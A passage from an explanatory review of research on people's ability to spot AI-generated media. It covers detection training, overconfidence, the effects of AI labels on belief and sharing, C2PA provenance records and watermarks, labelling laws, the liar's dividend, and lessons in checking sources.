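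Five people are enough to prove that somebody can do this, but not to show how common the skill is. The experiment also cannot show that using AI caused the skill, because nobody assigned these people to use it. Attentive readers may already have been good at judging prose and more likely to take up AI tools for their work. Milička and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of learning because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback, though the gains were much smaller than the gap between Russell's two groups.

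Experience reading students' work does not seem to be enough. In *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?* (2025), Fiedler and Döpke found that 63 lecturers in Germany did only slightly better than guessing on excerpts from theses. Lecturers seldom find out for certain which students used a chatbot, so they get little of the feedback that helped the Czech readers. People who write with AI every day do get that feedback, because they always know which text came from the model.

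The evidence on images is similarly mixed. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who said they had seen deepfakes before scored 65%, against 58% for the rest, but experience with photo editing made no reliable difference. Before training, Kamali and colleagues' analysts did about as well as the general public. Analysts who rarely used generative AI mistook 41% of real photographs for AI images, compared with 19% for daily users, though each group had only about ten people.

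Few studies have tested whether training helps people detect AI-generated audio. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples beforehand helped listeners only slightly. Geissler and colleagues warn that people who have learned to spot AI images may wrongly assume they can also detect AI voices.

### Confidence before and after training

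Untrained people tend to overestimate their skill. In their earlier research on AI faces, Dawel and colleagues found that the most confident people made the most errors. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rules people learned from older, cruder generators. Readers in Milička and colleagues' study also made most of their mistakes when they felt most certain, but feedback largely corrected this.

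Dawel and colleagues' training improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. People's confidence reflected how well they were doing only after the training. Lessons on spotting artifacts have a less consistent effect on calibration. Chen and colleagues' participants rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. On AI faces, one session raised their confidence from 77% to 85% and their accuracy from 52% to 71%, so they were still overconfident, but less so. On real faces, their confidence stayed at about 80% while their accuracy fell to 59%, so they became more overconfident.

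### Whether the lessons work on newer images

The main objection to this training is that it may already be out of date. Dawel and colleagues taught people with StyleGAN3 faces, and the analysts studied diffusion images from 2024. Das reports that newer images are harder to recognise, and if they contain fewer errors, teaching people to look for errors will help less.

Research on altered passport photographs supports the objection. Gray and colleagues describe two experiments on morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use one document. In one, training helped people spot morphs that had blurred hair and jawlines. In the other, the researchers removed such flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

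Learning to spot fake faces from one generator seems to help somewhat with faces from another. Chen and colleagues trained people only on StyleGAN3 faces, many with obvious flaws, but their tests included cleaner faces from the older StyleGAN2. The published averages imply that after one session, the share of StyleGAN2 faces people correctly called fake rose from about 36% to 59%, while the share of real faces they wrongly called fake rose only from 36% to 41%. The researchers concluded that the skill had not transferred, because people did much worse on the StyleGAN2 faces. I think the gains suggest that some of it did, although the two generators are closely related and practice may have contributed.

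Dawel and colleagues reply that their method does not depend on errors. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) quotes Dawel as saying that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Averageness might remain a useful cue for longer than errors do if it comes from the way generators learn. But the Firefly faces that Ivory and colleagues tested looked slightly more distinctive than real ones, so people trained to treat distinctive faces as human could do worse on them than untrained people. Dawel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the training works on other generators or that its benefits last.

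Geissler and colleagues reply that careful looking is a general skill, that laws may restrict the best generators, and that people who spread disinformation often use cheap tools whose errors remain visible. The point about cheap tools is the most convincing, because training that helps people catch only carelessly made fakes is still useful if many fakes are made that way. But cheap tools improve too, and careful looking helps only if a fake contains visible errors. Kamali and colleagues argue more modestly that brief training can complement detection software, which also struggles with new generators.

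Teachers can replace old examples with new ones, as both Dawel's and Geissler's teams suggest. But someone must first find the signs that reveal each new generator's output, and people have to learn them before the next generator eliminates them.

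## What labels, provenance records and warnings do to belief

Even well-trained viewers have to suspect a picture before they examine it, and outside an experiment nobody prompts them to. Few studies show how often people become suspicious on their own. In early 2024, DiResta and Goldstein examined 120 popular Facebook pages that posted many AI images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found no AI labels from Facebook on any of the pages, probably because Meta had not yet introduced them. The pages' popularity shows that unlabelled AI images can reach a large audience, but not that the audience was fooled, since people also like pictures they know are artificial.

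Book reviews offer better evidence of unprompted suspicion. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, using an AI model to score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. About 4% clearly raised the suspicion. The share was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, but below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history. Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist. Others apparently used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing.

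Dibia did not know which books AI had written, so the reviews cannot show how often the suspicions were right. Counting complaints also misses readers who were fooled and those who noticed but didn't mind. The sample consists of the critical reviews that other customers found most helpful, so 4% is not the share of readers who suspect AI.

What people share may depend on how confident they are in their judgments as well as how accurate they are. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made by generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants judged 62% correctly and were 64% sure on average, but their confidence varied much less than their accuracy. The least accurate quarter got 45% right and were 62% sure, while the most accurate quarter got 82% right and were 67% sure.

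Overconfident people, whose certainty exceeded their accuracy, were more willing to share the videos with family or friends. An increase of one standard deviation in overconfidence was associated with an increase of a third of a point in willingness to share, on a seven-point scale. When the researchers analysed individual videos, they found this link only for videos that people judged to be real. For videos judged to be AI-made, greater overconfidence was associated with less willingness to share. Perhaps people act more readily on judgements they feel sure of. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the researchers did not vary people's confidence, and asking about a video's origin just before asking about sharing may have made origin matter more than usual.

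### Labels on images

Labels spare people the work of detection. Process labels identify items made by AI, and harm labels identify items that may mislead. Some items need only one of the two. A true story with an AI illustration needs only a process label, while a false story with a real photograph may need only a harm label.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label, and later rated how much they believed the post's claim. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and asked whether the pictured events had really happened. The participants were in three groups, two of which saw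 labels on three of the AI images.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "AI-generated" | −0.14 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "False" | −0.23 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first | "Manipulated" | −0.27 SD |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second | AI-generated and could mislead | −0.34 SD |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "AI-generated" | −0.27 SD |
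| Pawelczyk and colleagues | "Misleading" | −0.28 SD |

The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's answers vary. These effects are modest. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 SD puts the average person who saw the label at about the 44th percentile of belief among people who did not see it, and a drop of 0.34 SD puts that person at about the 37th.

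In Wittenberg's first experiment, the label "Manipulated" reduced belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between their two labels, but their "Misleading" label also included small print identifying the media as AI-generated. The study therefore compared an AI label with and without a warning, which is a weaker test of wording.

Labels changed what people believed more than what they intended to do. Averaged over all labels, willingness to share fell by 0.15 SD in Wittenberg's first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that users considered more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, but that these labels did not reduce engagement. These results suggest that platforms can use labels to inform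 people without punishing artists who use AI, but that labels will do little to stop a fake from spreading.

Every image in Wittenberg's experiments was misleading, so believing less was always the right response. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) instead showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI or human-made images. Labels slightly increased the share of false claims with AI images that people rejected, from 82.1% to 84.9%.

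The labels also did some harm. People who saw them were less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as a sign that the post was true. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, with a d′ of 0.41 compared with 0.47 in the group without labels. The shifts in belief are clear, but this overall difference only just reaches statistical significance.

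### Labels on headlines and arguments

Labels affect belief in headlines much as they affect belief in images. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" lowered belief in headlines and willingness to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Its effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision, so a label that explained what the AI had done might do less damage to trust in an honest newspaper.

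*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) supports the main result with a probability sample of British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most of these experiments. *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026) partly conflicts with that result, reporting that labels made true social media posts about science less credible and false ones more credible. The experiment had just over 400 participants, according to The Debrief. None of the image experiments found that a label made the false claim beneath it more believable, so the increase in credibility for false posts needs to be replicated before anybody bases policy on it.

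Labels seem to have the least effect on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, yet support rose about as much in that group as in the unlabelled one. The data rule out a loss of more than about 1.7 points, which is less than a fifth of the persuasive effect.

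The word "expert" may have given the AI some authority that an ordinary label would not. But there is also a good reason for labels to affect images and arguments differently. A picture of an explosion is evidence that something exploded only if the picture is real, so it loses nearly all its value once the viewer knows that AI made it, whereas an argument for paying athletes is just as strong whoever wrote it. If that explains the difference, labels can help against invented events but will do little about mass-produced political persuasion.

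### What a missing label suggests

No platform labels everything, so people may infer that an unlabelled item is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this. On a belief scale from 0 to 1, labelling an AI image lowered belief in it by about 0.09, while seeing labels on some posts raised belief in unlabelled images by about 0.02.

If these two effects stayed the same however many images a platform labelled, labelling a third of AI images would reduce average belief in AI images by less than 0.02, compared with 0.09 for labelling all of them. If the platform labelled fewer than about one in six, the false reassurance would outweigh the benefit. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment labelled half the AI images and people might infer less from a missing label if they seldom saw labels.

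The extra trust went mainly to real photographs. Their ratings rose by 0.024, while those of unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could have been due to chance. Greater trust in real photographs is welcome unless someone has attached a false claim to one, as in Höltervennhoff's experiment.

Larger experiments differ on how much partial labelling makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, also found this effect, but *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it. Labels in the second study changed what people thought about an image's origin but not whether they thought it truthful. The effect is probably real but small, and how much it matters depends on how many AI images go unlabelled.

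### How provenance records and watermarks work

A platform can label an upload automatically only if something in the file shows where it came from. One option is a provenance record, which is attached to the file and describes how it was made and edited. The main standard for these records comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a camera or AI tool that supports the standard creates a picture, it records what made the picture, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a secret key. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry for each change. A platform can then use a matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the picture still fits the fingerprint. If both checks pass, the platform can display a label.

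A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. The generator makes many tiny changes that people cannot notice but a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID works this way. A watermark carries less information than the record, usually little more than which company's tools made the item, and a detector for one company's watermark may not recognise another's.

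Rijsbosch and colleagues tested how well platforms use these signals. In September 2026 they made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X did worst, with 7 of 17.

The system failed at several points:

- Some tools do not take part. Two of the 17 files, both from the generator Luma, had a visible mark but no signal that the researchers' software could read.
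- Platforms overlook signals that are there. The other 15 files all carried one, but many of those uploads still received no label.
- Platforms discard records. When the researchers downloaded their files again, most of the original signals had gone, although Google's and OpenAI's own detectors could still find theirs.
- Viewers may never see the label. On Instagram, 40% of AI labels appeared only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. On YouTube, 18% did.

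The team also looked for AI content that other people had posted. Among 400 posts about subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. By the rough calculation above, this level of coverage does slightly more good than harm. The true coverage may differ, because the researchers found the deepfakes by eye and would have missed the most convincing ones. Five posts had an AI label although the researchers saw no clear sign of AI in them.

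A perfect provenance record can confirm that a camera took a photograph of a flood, but not that the flood happened this week or in the town named in the caption. A missing record is very weak evidence that a picture is AI-generated, since most genuine pictures have no record either.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. It also requires those who use AI to make a deepfake to visibly say so. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues.

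The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 define deepfakes broadly. A realistic picture of a person or event that could plausibly exist can count as one even if its maker didn't intend to deceive anyone. But the AI Act exempts individuals acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover many of the people who post deepfakes. The code of practice for Article 50 includes standard EU icons, which could replace the different labels that platforms now use.

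A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public security and people's rights. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them, so a platform can miss many deepfakes without clearly breaking the law.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as images, audio and video, and require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. They also penalise people who remove labels or who falsely label human-made work as AI-generated, which can discredit a real photograph. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, requires clear and conspicuous disclosures for AI-made images, video and audio.

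These laws mainly call for process labels. The experiments suggest that people will be able to identify AI-made content from such labels, which is useful in itself, and will believe misleading images slightly less, but that the labels will not separate true content from false.

### The cost of general suspicion

People who distrust everything they see because labels miss so much would mostly be distrusting real things, since most of what they see is real. Two earlier studies that Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise found that warnings about deepfakes made viewers more sceptical of videos whether or not the videos were fake. In their own experiment, 67% of people shown perfectly accurate labels said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have prompted some of these answers, but they still show how easily people suspect real pictures.

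Politicians can exploit this suspicion. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a true recording or report as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal and then read a made-up response from the politician. Falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician when participants had read a report, but mostly failed when they had watched a video. However, the experiments took place before anybody could generate a convincing video by typing a sentence, and false denials may work better against video as people learn how easy this has become.

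Constant suspicion is also tiring. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 items, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". This decline reflects a persistent minority, since fewer than a quarter of the participants judged that many texts. In *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026), Cuihua Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, and one of Xue's co-authors, compares AI misinformation to pollution. She argues that trusting one's eyes used to save effort, and that making scepticism the default shifts the burden from platforms to each user. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits Loth's results. Platforms can take back some of the work. LinkedIn added a button for reporting low-quality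 AI posts, and the reports cut the reach of such posts by 40% in the first month.

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that alarm about AI-generated misinformation is excessive. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful and easy to find for people who want them, so a larger supply changes little. They also argued that better quality adds little, because a real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people, and that personalised messages persuade only slightly.

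Newer evidence challenges parts of this argument without overturning it. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views, so they reach people who were not looking for them. But nobody measured how many viewers believed them. Gallegos and colleagues' messages moved opinion by almost ten points, but the policies were chosen because few people had firm views about them. The argument is weakest for crime, since a fraudster with a cloned voice needs to fool only one family. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that AI-made scams, blackmail and sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

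### Lessons in checking sources

Schools can teach pupils to look for artifacts in a picture or to find out where it came from. To check the source, pupils leave the post, look up who published it, and search for other reports of the same event. This works equally well on output from old and new generators. It can also expose a false caption on a genuine photograph, which artifact lessons and AI labels will not reveal.

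The evidence for such lessons comes mostly from studies of websites. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons in American high schools (*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, 2022). Teachers showed students how professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar site to see what others say about it. Among 499 students, those who took the lessons improved more at judging credibility than those in comparison classes. The study did not test AI images, but the method does not depend on how a picture looks. It takes time, so people are unlikely to use it on every post, and it requires something to search for. Someone who gets a call from a relative's cloned voice would do better to hang up and call the relative back on a known number.

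Looking for errors remains the more familiar advice. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of how people judge art, respondents reported using this strategy most often. Those who used it tended, like the other respondents, to credit the pictures they liked best to human artists. The researchers had removed pictures with obvious defects, which made this a hard test of the strategy, but people face much the same difficulty with pictures from newer generators.

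Either kind of lesson could leave pupils too confident. In Xue's experiment, people who rated their AI literacy highly were better at judging videos, but they overestimated their ability by more than others did. Schools therefore need to test what pupils can do instead of asking how skilled they feel. The OECD plans to do this in PISA 2029, its international survey of 15-year-olds. In the new Media and AI Literacy assessment, students will use search, social media and generative AI tools in a simulated online environment, and will be tested on how well they evaluate and use what they find.
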